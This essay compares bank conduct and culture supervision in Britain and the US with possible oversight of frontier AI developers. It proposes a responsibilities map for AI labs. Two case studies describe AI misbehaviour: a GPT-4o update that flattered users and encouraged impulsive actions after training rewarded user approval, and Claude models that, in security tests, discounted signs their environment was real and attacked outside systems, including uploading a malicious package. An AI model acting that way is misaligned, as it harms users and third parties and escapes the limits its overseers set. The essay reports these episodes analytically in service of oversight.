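# Bank conduct and culture supervision as a model for overseeing AI developers' safety culture

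## What conduct risk is and how the UK's Financial Conduct Authority supervises it

After the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors began to examine how banks treat their customers and what bank staff consider normal behaviour, as well as banks' capital. Some people now want similar oversight for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Whether that would work depends a good deal on what bank supervisors did and what resulted, and Britain's published record is a convenient place to start.

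Supervision means continuing oversight of a firm by officials who can demand non-public information and use judgement in acting on it. It differs from writing rules and from punishing firms that break them. For example, a supervisor can visit a bank that has broken no rule, ask how it decides bonuses, and tell the board that the answer is poor.

Two British regulators supervise large banks. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, handles prudential supervision, which checks whether a firm can survive losses. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which opened in 2013, supervises conduct risk, the risk that the behaviour of a firm or its staff harms customers or the integrity of markets. A bank can do well on solvency while doing badly on conduct, because cheating customers is often profitable for years and profits add to capital.

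Payment protection insurance, or PPI, is the standard British example of harm to customers. Banks sold it alongside loans and credit cards to cover the repayments if the borrower fell ill or lost a job. They sold it to many people who could never have claimed on it, and to some who did not know they had bought it. By the end of 2015 the scandal had cost the banks £25 billion, according to the BBC's *Banking culture inquiry shelved by regulator FCA*. Customers could claim compensation until August 2019, so the final cost was higher.

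The LIBOR scandal harmed a market rather than customers who had been mis-sold a product. LIBOR was an interest rate that banks worked out each day from their own estimates of what it would cost them to borrow from one another, and lenders and traders around the world used it in their contracts. Traders at several banks asked the colleagues who submitted the estimates to raise or lower them slightly, because a small change in the rate made the traders' own positions more valuable. Whoever was on the other side of a contract that day lost money.

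In both cases many people took part, or watched, without finding it strange. That is why supervisors became interested in firm culture, the unwritten norms that guide what people in a firm do when no rule applies or the rules are ignored. William Dudley used the word in a similar sense when he led the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and the FCA's *Messages from the Engine Room* (2020) similarly defines culture as "the habitual mindsets and behaviours that characterise an organisation". Safety culture is the part of a firm's culture that determines how staff notice, report and act on dangers. It applies when a rate submitter gets an odd request from a trader and when an engineer gets an odd test result.

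### How the FCA questions banks

In 2015 the FCA started a programme for wholesale banks, which deal mainly with companies and other financial institutions. The FCA did not define conduct risk for them, so each bank had to write its own definition. The FCA's *5 Conduct Questions Industry Feedback for 2017* (2018) explains that this work prepares a firm to design and monitor its own changes. By 2017 nearly all the banks had a definition. Some had worded theirs with legal exposure in mind rather than the harm they might do, and the FCA complained that firms still looked inward, at whether staff followed the rules.

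The FCA then put five questions to every bank. In substance they are:

1. What does the firm do, ahead of trouble, to find the conduct risks in its business?
2. How does it get staff in every function, from the trading desk to the back office, to feel responsible for conduct?
3. What support does it give them to improve conduct?
4. How do the board and top executives oversee conduct, and do they weigh it when they make strategic decisions?
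5. Does anything else the firm does undermine these efforts?

From 2016 the FCA held an annual conduct meeting with each of the largest banks, usually with the bank's top executives. The first round focused on how banks find risks and the next on how they make staff feel responsible. The FCA gave each bank confidential feedback and once a year published what the banks had told it, without naming them, so that others could adopt what worked. It set no pass mark, and its *Progress and challenges* (2019) describes the questions as a "coaching tool".

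According to the yearly reports, banks whose business units traced their own work from end to end did better than banks where the compliance department led the search for risks, which made less progress or had to repeat the search. Most banks had built dashboards for desk heads that counted things such as late training and breached trading limits. The FCA's *5 Conduct Questions Industry Feedback for 2016* (2017) warns that staff change their behaviour once they know what the firm measures, and that a bank may take "false comfort" from its metrics unless it keeps changing them.

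As this programme was starting, the FCA dropped a more public one. Its business plan had promised a thematic review, a study of one topic across many firms, on culture in banks. Officials eventually decided that the review would cover how banks appraise and promote middle managers and whether staff can raise concerns. On 19 October 2015, Tracey McDermott, the acting chief executive, decided to stop it after the first phase. The FCA sent the banks formal letters on 18 December, and the press soon reported the story. The decision looked bad because the Treasury had recently declined to reappoint McDermott's predecessor, Martin Wheatley, a fierce critic of the banks.

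In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), Members of Parliament questioned the FCA's leaders about the decision to stop its work on banking culture. John Griffith-Jones, the chairman, denied any pressure from the Treasury. McDermott said the Banking Standards Board, an industry-created body, was looking at "precisely the same issue", and that banks differed so much that a high-level snapshot would help nobody. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA responses to FOIA on decision to cease work on banking culture* (2016), the FCA also cited work that banks had already begun and the coming Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes named managers answerable for defined areas. The FCA said it would instead pursue culture with each firm individually. The committee's chair, Andrew Tyrie, concluded that the FCA could have handled the decision better.

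The reasons are plausible, but the decision moved the work out of public view. It also postponed finding out whether junior and middle-ranking staff behave differently after these programmes, a question the FCA had thought worth asking.

In 2019 the FCA invited 18 wholesale banks, one at a time, to send ten staff each, at about vice-president level and with about ten years in the industry. Until then it had heard mostly from executives. The staff filled in a short anonymous survey and then talked with officials for 90 minutes. They seemed better informed in the survey than in the discussion. Over 95% rated their ability to identify conduct risk as high or very high, but many could name only one or two kinds. About 90% said their firm's corporate purpose was clear, but some of them then described another firm's.

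The discussions covered topics that the abandoned review was meant to examine. Only 44% felt strongly that staff at all levels could always raise concerns. Participants knew the official whistleblowing channels but saw them as a last resort, and they found it harder to challenge everyday business decisions, especially those involving revenue. They were annoyed that some colleagues who behaved poorly still got promoted. Only a handful of about 180 people said that anyone had asked them to help find the conduct risks in their own unit. Some IT and support staff thought conduct risk had nothing to do with them.

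The FCA also asked for pay records. Banks reported that 5,287 of 55,004 staff had received a rise of 10% or more because of good conduct, and that 750 had received a cut of that size for bad conduct. The FCA thought the number of rises was "significantly overstated" because some banks had counted generously and some had not accounted for a general increase in bonuses. Staff mostly expected good conduct to earn a gift voucher or public thanks.

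The FCA learned a fair amount about how far banks had absorbed the programmes, but not how much harm the programmes prevented or whether banks with good ones harmed fewer people than banks with poor ones. In 2017 and again in 2018, it said it was too early to judge their effectiveness. In 2019 it found progress "patchy or in danger of stalling" in some cases. A year later it reported a positive effect, but its evidence was greater staff awareness, and the same report described staff's ability to spot conduct risk in their daily work as "unacceptably weak".

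### Asking for outcomes

The Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor whether they do. The outcomes concern the design of products, their price and value, whether customers understand them, and the support customers get afterwards. A bank now has to show what happened to the people who bought a product, and describing its training is no longer enough.

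In practice, the FCA has paid a lot of attention to evidence. The law firm Linklaters observed in *On Consumer Duty, some inspiration* that many of the criticisms in the FCA's first review of how retail banks were applying the Duty concerned banks' evidence and not their conduct as such. Another law firm, Browne Jacobson, interprets the FCA's 2026 priorities in *FCA retail banking regulatory priorities* as a shift in focus from putting the Duty in place to "what firms can demonstrate through data". Data on outcomes measures harm more directly than a count of training sessions does, though a firm can presumably become good at producing outcome data too. Since the Duty protects retail customers, it would have been far more relevant to PPI than to LIBOR.

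The newest rules concern non-financial misconduct, meaning bullying, harassment and violence at work. Since 1 September 2026, serious cases between colleagues have counted as breaches of the FCA's conduct rules at other financial firms, as they already did at banks. The FCA had called such misconduct a significant concern in 2019. It bears fairly directly on conduct risk, because people who are afraid of a colleague do not challenge that colleague's decisions. But in the 2019 sessions the FCA also found banks where conduct risk had come to mean almost nothing except well-being and personal misbehaviour, and other risks were neglected.

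### A test case: the flattering GPT-4o update

An episode at OpenAI, which the FCA does not supervise, closely fits the definition of conduct risk. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

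OpenAI explained the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

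In OpenAI's review before launch, the new version did well in automated evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it, but the release process included no test for it. The company launched the new version because of the good results, despite the testers' impressions, and afterwards called this "the wrong call".

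Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a more critical account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened an internal channel to discuss the sycophancy, and that the winning version stood out in the A/B test partly because users were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both there was a warning and OpenAI gave more weight to the metrics.

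OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good. But the version it had restored was also rather sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The withdrawn update was live for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of these cases. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and outside researchers found it safer, though still weak at noticing a harmful pattern over a long conversation. OpenAI's *Addendum to the GPT-5 system card* reports that an update that October cut undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80%. In October 2026, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on a range of claims that *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*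 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares to earlier ones against Meta.

If a supervisor had put the five questions to OpenAI in March 2025 and pressed on how the company finds risks, the answers would probably have exposed the missing test. OpenAI could name sycophancy as a risk, but it could not have named a check that would stop a launch because of it. A supervisor who did not press might well have left satisfied, because the company could point to red teams, evaluations for cyberattacks and bioweapons, and safety checks aimed mostly at malicious users. The FCA's habit of letting firms define conduct risk for themselves would have made this worse, because a developer that defined it as misuse by bad actors would have been doing well by its own definition.

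OpenAI would have done well on staff responsibility, and deservedly, because its testers noticed the problem and spoke up. But they had no formal weight in the decision. A supervisor who asked what support the testers had might have discovered this, or might have assumed that a company that runs expert testing supports its testers. A supervisor who asked how top executives weigh conduct in strategic decisions could also easily have missed the update, because OpenAI expected it to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance.

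An annual meeting would also have been too infrequent to stop this update. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and this one was released and withdrawn within a week. An interview could not have shown that several changes, each good on its own, would combine badly, because finding that out requires testing the finished model. A demand for outcome data, like the Consumer Duty's, would have revealed a different gap. At the time, OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, so it had little evidence of what was happening to vulnerable users.

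The last of the five questions, whether anything else the firm does undermines its efforts, looks the most useful here. By April 2025 OpenAI was treating the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT as an important measure, and its training process had begun to reward users' approval. Banks had created a similar problem by paying their staff to sell PPI. A supervisor who asked again that October would have found that the head of ChatGPT had just declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

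## The Senior Managers regime and named responsibility at AI developers

In its account of the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI explains which tests it ran and which one it lacked, but doesn't name anyone who was answerable for the gap. British regulators had a similar problem with banks after 2008. They often struggled to show that any particular person was responsible for a breach, because large banks made decisions in committees and many of their staff reported to more than one boss. The law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn quotes a parliamentary commission that complained in 2013 of senior executives sheltering behind an "accountability firewall". Parliament legislated the same year, and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) took effect at banks in March 2016. It later spread to insurers and most other financial firms.

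### How the regime assigns responsibility

Regulators vet the people who hold certain important jobs at a bank, called senior management functions. These include the chief executive, the finance director, the chair of the board, the heads of risk and compliance, and whoever runs operations and technology. The bank checks that its candidate is "fit and proper" and then applies to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) or the FCA, which can refuse. In the financial year 2024–25, the PRA approved 1,130 applications and the FCA 5,264, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025).

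The bank must attach a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that manager is answerable for. It must also keep a responsibilities map of the whole firm, showing who holds which area and who reports to whom. The map is useful mainly for finding gaps. If the technology chief's statement covers the bank's own systems but no manager's statement covers the systems a contractor runs, a supervisor can see the gap before anything breaks.

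The duty of responsibility gives these documents legal force. A regulator can penalise a senior manager if the firm broke a regulatory requirement in that manager's area of responsibility and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent or end the breach. Reasonable steps are those one could fairly expect a person in that position to take.

The regulator has to prove all of this. The original plan would have required senior managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but the government dropped that requirement before the regime began, which made cases a good deal harder to bring. Financial Reporter's *'Reckless' senior bankers face jail under new law* quotes Greg Brandman, a lawyer at Eversheds, who welcomed the change and expected people to see the accompanying crime of reckless bank management as largely political. A statement of responsibilities helps a regulator prove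 who was responsible for an area, but not what a sensible manager would have done there.

Some staff below the senior managers, such as traders and financial advisers, have jobs that could still do significant harm to the firm or its customers. The firm, rather than the regulators, vets these staff and must certify every year that they are fit and proper. In June 2025 about 139,000 people held certificates.

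Finally, conduct rules apply to nearly all staff, but not to ancillary staff such as cleaners and caterers. They require people to act with integrity, to use due skill, care and diligence, and to be open with regulators. Senior managers have extra rules, including one to take reasonable steps to make sure their part of the business complies with regulation.

### The Barclays and TSB cases

In June 2016 Barclays received an anonymous letter criticising a senior recruit and the way its chief executive, Jes Staley, had dealt with concerns about that person. Staley asked the bank's security team to find out who had written it. The team tried and failed. In May 2018 the FCA and the PRA fined Staley £642,430 in total for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. They thought he had an obvious conflict of interest, since the letter was partly about him, and should have kept his distance.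 They did not accuse him of lacking integrity, and he kept his job. (He left in 2021 over a different matter, his account of his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, for which the FCA later banned him from senior roles in finance. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025.)

The TSB case is closer to the problems of an AI developer. In April 2018 the bank moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform. The data arrived intact, but the platform malfunctioned. Many customers could not get at their money, and TSB did not return to normal until December. SABIS, a sister company owned by the same Spanish parent, had built the platform and ran it with many subcontractors. Before the move SABIS had confirmed in writing that it was ready, but much of the confirmation concerned what it expected to be true later. The PRA found that Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, had not taken reasonable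 steps to ensure that the bank supervised this outsourcing properly, and fined him £81,620 in April 2023. The two regulators had already fined TSB £48.65 million.

Both fines were for breaches of the conduct rules. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, there had still been no cases by mid-2026 under the duty of responsibility, which was supposed to be the regime's main enforcement tool. The conduct rules may be easier to use because a regulator does not first have to show that the firm broke a rule. But cases of any kind against individuals have been rare. Several respondents told HM Treasury in 2023 that the regulators had taken "very few" enforcement actions under the SMCR, and worried that some senior managers had stopped expecting any.

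### The evidence that it changed behaviour

The main official evaluation of the regime is by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, 2020). The PRA surveyed a balanced sample of 140 firms, along with individual senior managers and its own supervisors. It also used structured interviews, regulatory data and other bodies' publications. Around 95% of the firms said the regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour.

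Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, doubts that so much optimism is justified, partly because the 120 firms behind that figure were less than a tenth of the roughly 1,500 that the PRA regulated. The sample size seems a minor problem, since 120 well-chosen firms can represent 1,500 fairly well. The bigger problem is that firms were telling their own regulator that its scheme worked, and the senior people answering were partly assessing themselves. The FCA's 2019 sessions with middle-ranking bankers had shown how much such self-assessments can differ from what people know.

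Other evidence has a similar weakness. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions and reported a "meaningful and tangible" change in culture and attitudes to risk. Mondaq notes that the survey found less evidence of change among other staff. That fits the regime's design, which puts most of the pressure on senior managers. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) describes interviews in which some interviewees reported more conscientious decisions and clearer records of them.

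None of this work compares firms inside the regime with similar firms outside it. Banks joined in 2016 and most firms that only the FCA supervises joined years later, so researchers could have made a rough comparison by checking whether complaints or misconduct fell faster at the banks in the meantime. The banks' recovery from the PPI and LIBOR scandals would have complicated the results, but the comparison would have measured outcomes rather than opinions.

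The shortage of fines may be only weak evidence against the regime. *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Banking Regulation*, concludes that the lack of enforcement matters little except as a signal. Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* (2020) points out that the PRA regards the regime as mainly a supervisory tool. On this view, the benefit comes from ordinary supervision. An official with a question about outsourcing knows whom to call, and that person cannot say that a committee is responsible. This is plausible, and it would explain why executives report a change that hardly appears in the enforcement record. It also means that a country that copied the documents without employing supervisors to use them would probably benefit much less.

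### The reforms of 2026

In April 2026 the government and both regulators confirmed that they aim to halve the regime's burden on firms. The largest change would remove the certification requirements, including annual recertification, from statute and let the regulators replace them with lighter rules in their own rulebooks. Other changes would remove the detailed statutory requirements for statements of responsibilities and let firms appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for approval.

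HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) explains that Parliament put the regime's details in statute when confidence in financial regulation was low, and that ten years of experience suggested several of them added cost without improving governance or conduct. Firms with many certified staff described thousands of assessments a year, involving personnel departments, compliance staff and line managers. Some said the certificate had become a formality.

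The consultation drew 58 responses, mostly from financial firms and their trade bodies, and a significant majority favoured removing certification from the statute. A small minority objected because they thought certification reinforced accountability below the top level and feared that standards would diverge without it, particularly at smaller firms. On approvals, a minority worried that firms would appoint unsuitable people under pressure from group headquarters. The Treasury replied that the regulators would keep their rule-making powers and could act if risks appeared. Neither side seems to have had good data on whether annual certification prevented misconduct.

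The regulators published their detailed proposals on 22 October 2026. The FCA expects the changes to save firms £229.9 million a year, about 53% of the regime's cost to them, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). The FCA also concedes that it could have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* raise a similar concern about notification.

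The changes to the statute depend on a bill that had passed the House of Lords and reached committee stage in the Commons by 27 November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026). In the Lords, Lord Sikka said weakening the regime was an example of dismantling the post-2008 reforms, according to Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] Debate*. In another speech recorded by Parallel Parliament, Lord Altrincham welcomed the cut and doubted that the regime worked quite as peers would expect.

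Britain is keeping named senior managers and the duty of responsibility but dropping annual certificates for a very large number of staff. A similar regime for AI developers could reasonably start with the two elements Britain is keeping.

### A responsibilities map for an AI developer

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines why the models behaved as they did and judges their behaviour misaligned. A financial supervisor would also want to know who was responsible for ensuring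 that the tests could not reach real systems.

The SMCR has no category for AI developers. Some respondents to the Treasury's 2023 call for evidence suggested a senior management function covering AI and data, but they had financial firms in mind. Applying the regime to a developer is therefore hypothetical, and the roles in this map are invented and do not describe how Anthropic divides its work.

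| Post | Answers for |
|---|---|
| Chief executive | Every area on the map has an owner with enough staff and authority |
| Head of evaluations | Each test is safe to run, including the isolation of its environment and any work by contractors |
| Head of security | Network controls work as specified, and someone notices unexpected outside traffic |
| Head of safety | The company runs the tests it needs, and someone independent can stop a test or a launch |
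| Head of incident response | The company stops a failure quickly, tells those affected and looks for similar ones |

Without a map, the head of evaluations could plausibly excuse themselves by saying that networks belong to security, and the head of security could plausibly say that the team had built what the testers asked for. This map makes the head of evaluations responsible for the test environment, because that person decides when a test starts and can refuse to start it until someone has shown that the environment is closed. The head of security is also a defensible choice, since that person probably understands networks better. Either choice is better than making nobody responsible, and debating it is much more useful before an incident than after one.

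The head of evaluations would still be answerable if a contractor had set up the environment. Abarca's case is a fair guide, because a contractor's assurance that the sandbox has no internet connection resembles SABIS's assurance that its platform was ready. A manager who accepts such an assurance without checking it has probably not done enough.

The map would also have to stay current. Since April 2026, British firms have had up to six months to report changes to their statements and maps. That may suit a bank, but at a company that updates its models as often as OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a six-month-old map could easily still list someone who had moved to another team.

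The duty of responsibility applies only if the firm broke a requirement, so it would seldom apply at an AI developer until some rule required companies to isolate dangerous tests, or at least to follow their own published safety procedures. A conduct rule requiring due skill and care would not depend on a breach by the firm, but a regulator would have to argue about what care means in a job that hardly existed a few years ago.

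Much of the answer does not depend on settled practice in AI, because engineers have long known how to isolate a computer from the internet and check that the isolation works. Before a test in which a model will carry out attacks, a manager could have someone try to reach an outside address from inside the environment, block outgoing connections by default, and set an alarm for any that get through. These steps take little effort and the reason for them was clear in advance, so it would be hard to argue that a manager who skipped them all had acted reasonably.

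Anthropic found that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It is less clear whether a manager should have foreseen that and had someone watch the model's reasoning during the test for signs of doubt. Perhaps that was too much to expect before the first incident. Once the company knew of one, it would be reasonable to expect the manager to have other tests searched for the same fault and to pause similar tests until the search was done. The standard rises with what the manager knows, so a regulator would have to establish who knew what and when.

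If a supervisor judged reasonable steps by industry practice, a fault shared by several leading developers would excuse them all. Meta and Google also confirmed in 2026 that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN (August 2026) and *The Indian Express* (September 2026). The supervisor could instead ask each developer to write down, before the next round of tests, what its head of evaluations will check, and then hold that person to it. Developers would be tempted to write short lists, as some banks wrote narrow definitions of conduct risk, so the supervisor would need enough technical knowledge to reject inadequate ones.

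### Defensive managers and reluctant candidates

Some interviewees in the study on Oxford Law Blogs said the SMCR makes managers "lawyer up", avoid risk and cover their backs. Others praised clearer documentation, and the two groups may partly have been describing the same record-keeping. At an AI developer, a signed record of who checked the network before a cyberattack test would be worth the trouble. Paperwork does harm when it replaces a check, as it did at TSB, where the PRA fined the manager who relied on it.

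Risk avoidance is more worrying, because a head of evaluations who could lose money or a career over a dangerous test might run fewer of them. The company would then know less about what its models can do, even though nobody had broken a rule. The map therefore makes the head of safety answerable for tests the company fails to run. This accountability would not remove the problem, because missing tests are much harder to notice than tests that go wrong.

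There is also some evidence that liability deters people from taking senior jobs. When the regime began in 2016, Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in* reported that some bankers were avoiding senior posts and playing down their importance. Ten years later, several firms told HM Treasury that the regime deters candidates from abroad, particularly Americans. According to DLA Piper, the PRA's evaluation also identified a lack of diversity in recruitment as an unintended effect. However, firms have an obvious interest in saying that a rule drives away talent. Banks have evidently continued to fill the jobs, and HSF Kramer observes that Britain still ranks second only to New York as a financial centre.

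AI developers might find it harder than banks do to fill roles that carry named responsibility. Far fewer people can run evaluations of a frontier model than can run a bank's compliance department, and they could take a similar job somewhere without such a regime. Several of the largest developers are American, so a British scheme might not cover the responsible manager. The fines in the British cases would also do little to deter an executive with valuable shares. Losing the regulator's approval, and with it the right to do the job anywhere in the industry, would be a more serious threat, but that would require a regulator with the power to approve managers.

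Personal liability could also make developers less open. Anthropic published a good deal about its incidents, but if one of its managers had faced a fine, that manager's lawyer would presumably have advised saying less. Banking rules address this partly by requiring managers personally to be open with the regulator, so a manager who hides a failure commits a second breach. An AI regime could copy that rule and let the regulator count prompt reporting in a manager's favour when deciding whether the manager took reasonable steps.

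## The New York Fed's attempt to change bank culture, and the evidence

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which examines large Wall Street banks for the US central bank, tried to change bank culture mostly by persuasion, whereas Britain gave its regulators legal powers over individual managers. William Dudley, the New York Fed's president from 2009 to 2018, made the case to senior bankers in October 2014.

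### Dudley's argument

In *Enhancing Financial Stability by Improving Culture in the Financial Services Industry* (2014), Dudley argued that there had been too much misconduct at the largest US banks to blame on a few rogue traders, and blamed the firms' norms. The banks had paid far more than $100 billion in fines since 2008, and the misconduct had continued after the crisis. The fines do show that misconduct was widespread, but norms are only one possible cause. Dudley also mentioned that some banks were perhaps too big to manage, that bonuses were linked to short-term profits, and that banks had shifted from serving long-term clients to trading against counterparties. Any of these could produce misconduct at a bank with fairly ordinary norms.

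The next premise is that a firm's leaders largely determine its norms, by example and through decisions about hiring, pay and promotion. This is plausible for most of a bank's business but less so for LIBOR, where, as Dudley acknowledged, traders were often more loyal to a network of traders at other banks than to their employer. The head of one bank can't do much to change a norm that traders share across the industry.

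Dudley also thought supervisors could not fix the problem themselves. They don't have enough "boots on the ground" to find every kind of bad behaviour in a giant bank, and they cannot order a bank to have a good culture. Bank staff are better placed to notice misconduct, so they need reasons to prevent and report it.

Dudley ended by warning that if bad behaviour persisted, people would conclude that the banks were too big and complex to manage, and the banks would have to be "dramatically downsized and simplified". The threat gave the audience a reason to listen, but the New York Fed could not have broken up a bank on its own, and no US regulator has broken up a large bank because of its culture.

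### The survey, the bond and the registry

One of the three tools Dudley proposed was an anonymous annual survey of bank staff, with the same questions at every bank. An independent third party would run it and share the results with supervisors, who could then compare banks.

Another was to pay senior managers, and others who take large risks, partly in debt that the bank would pay out much later. Shareholders gain when a gamble succeeds, but debt holders are never repaid more than the bank owes them, so they have less reason to gamble. In Dudley's example, the manager waits five years and then receives the money in equal parts over the next five, so the last part of a bonus for 2014 would arrive in 2024. Dudley chose a decade because illegal behaviour can take years to surface and more years to lead to a fine.

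The debt would also serve as a "performance bond". If managers and risk-takers at a bank held $500 million of it and regulators fined the bank $300 million, the bank might take $200 million of the fine from that debt and the rest from shareholders. Everyone in the pool would lose 40% of their deferred debt, including people who had nothing to do with the offence. Dudley wanted losses shared this way to give managers a reason to watch their colleagues. Managers who left the bank would still have their debt at risk.

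The bond gives everyone a reason to stop a colleague from causing harm, but once harm has occurred, it also gives them a reason to hide it from the regulator. Dudley wanted regulators to be more lenient with firms that promptly report their own offences, which would help if the leniency were substantial and predictable.

Junior traders have little deferred pay to lose, so Dudley proposed an industry-wide registry of hiring and firing. Banks would report misconduct to it and would have to check it before hiring a trader or other financial professional. People in finance usually earn much more than they could elsewhere, so the risk of losing that premium for the rest of a career would deter misconduct even by someone with no savings. US securities brokers already file forms when licensed staff join or leave. Dudley wanted legal protection for employers who report in good faith and a way for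 employees to challenge an entry. He also wanted to ban anyone convicted of illegal activity from working anywhere in finance.

None of Dudley's three tools became a general requirement for US banks. In 2016 federal agencies proposed a rule requiring the largest firms to defer part of their executives' bonuses, but they had not finished it when Dudley retired in 2018. Britain came closer on two of the tools. The Banking Standards Board began surveying staff at its member banks every year, and British firms must ask a candidate's recent employers for references that cover misconduct. The New York Fed's *Ten Years of Governance and Culture Reform* (2024) mentions none of the three tools. It describes conferences, workshops, webinars and podcasts with nearly 200 experts.

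Three people who had followed the initiative from the start gave the New York Fed mixed verdicts for that review. Stuart Mackintosh, who runs the Group of Thirty, a body of senior financiers and officials, recalled that some colleagues had once thought culture too soft a subject for a report. He saw it as progress that people now understand the term. Ben Gully, a Canadian supervisor, called banks' descriptions of the culture they want "a work in progress". Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, thought that after some soul-searching everything had "reverted back to the mean", because individuals had not faced consequences for their mistakes.

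Dudley also had some doubts about persuasion. In *Panel Remarks at Worthy of Trust?* (2017), he said that telling employees to speak up does not work, and that managers have to welcome challenges and reward the people who make them. An initiative that consists mostly of conferences has a similar problem, because its organizers can tell bankers what a good culture looks like but don't decide who gets promoted.

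The initiative still holds a conference every year. The latest, on 6 October 2026, had one panel on AI culture and ethics and another on AI in the workplace, according to the New York Fed's *2026 Governance & Culture Reform Conference* (2026). The speakers came from universities, a bank, a charity and technology companies, but none came from a frontier AI developer. The New York Fed says the initiative's purpose is to foster discussion, which is much less than Dudley asked for in 2014.

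### Psychologists in the boardroom and a cap on growth

The Dutch central bank went further in examining culture. From about 2011 it employed organisational psychologists to study how the boards of banks and insurers make decisions. The psychologists read board papers, surveyed and interviewed directors, and sat in on meetings, where they could see who spoke, whether anyone contradicted the chief executive, and whether an objection ever changed a decision. They then told the board their findings, and regular supervisors could follow up.

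This method gets closer to behaviour than a survey does. A board may sincerely report that it welcomes challenge even though nobody has challenged the chief executive for a year, and an observer has a fair chance of noticing the lack of challenge. Directors presumably behave better with a psychologist in the room, but it is hard for a whole group to change its habits for an afternoon. The larger weakness is that the findings are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether boards ran their banks better after receiving them.

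The Federal Reserve used a much blunter tool on Wells Fargo, whose employees had opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. Dudley had cited the bank in 2017 as a place where staff felt they had to keep quiet and meet sales targets. In February 2018 the Fed barred the bank from growing beyond its end-of-2017 size of about $1.95 trillion in assets until it improved its governance and controls. The Fed lifted the cap in June 2025.

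The cap cost the bank more the longer the problems lasted, so the board could not treat it as a one-off expense, as it could a fine. It was probably the closest a US regulator has come to carrying out Dudley's threat. But the process took more than seven years, and we can learn little from it about culture specifically. The Fed's conditions concerned the board's oversight and risk management, and a bank can meet such conditions by improving its controls while its staff remain afraid of their managers.

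### Whether anyone can measure culture

The most famous attempt to measure bank culture is a coin-tossing experiment reported in *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, 2014). Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal recruited 128 employees of a large international bank, who had on average 11.5 years of experience in banking, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group answered questions about their work, to remind them that they were bankers, and the other answered questions on unrelated subjects. Each person then tossed a coin ten times, unobserved, and reported the results online, knowing which results would win about $20 a toss.

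Nobody could tell whether a particular banker had lied, but an honest group should win about half its tosses. Bankers who had not been prompted to think about work reported winning 51.6%, compared with 58.2% for those who had. Employees in other industries and students did not become more dishonest after similar reminders, and Cohn and colleagues concluded that the prevailing business culture in banking weakens honesty. The difference between the two groups of bankers was about two-thirds of a toss per person, and all of them worked at one bank.

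In *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (2019), Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo repeated the experiment with 768 bankers in the Asia-Pacific region and the Middle East, along with more than 500 people in other jobs (Collins, *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us*, 2022). Bankers who had been thinking about their work were not significantly more dishonest than those who had not.

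Cohn and colleagues replied that banks with a history of misconduct were probably less likely to let researchers in. This is plausible. The later team approached 27 institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed to take part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation*, whereas the original bank did trading and investment business. But selection would not make the broad claim about banking true. If the effect appears at one bank and not at others, culture varies between banks, and a supervisor has to examine each of them. Rahwan and colleagues also warn policy-makers against generalising from the first study.

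A supervisor could solve the selection problem by making every bank take part, but staff who knew that a regulator was counting would probably report their tosses more honestly. Surveys are easier to run, but staff can overrate themselves, as the FCA found in 2019.

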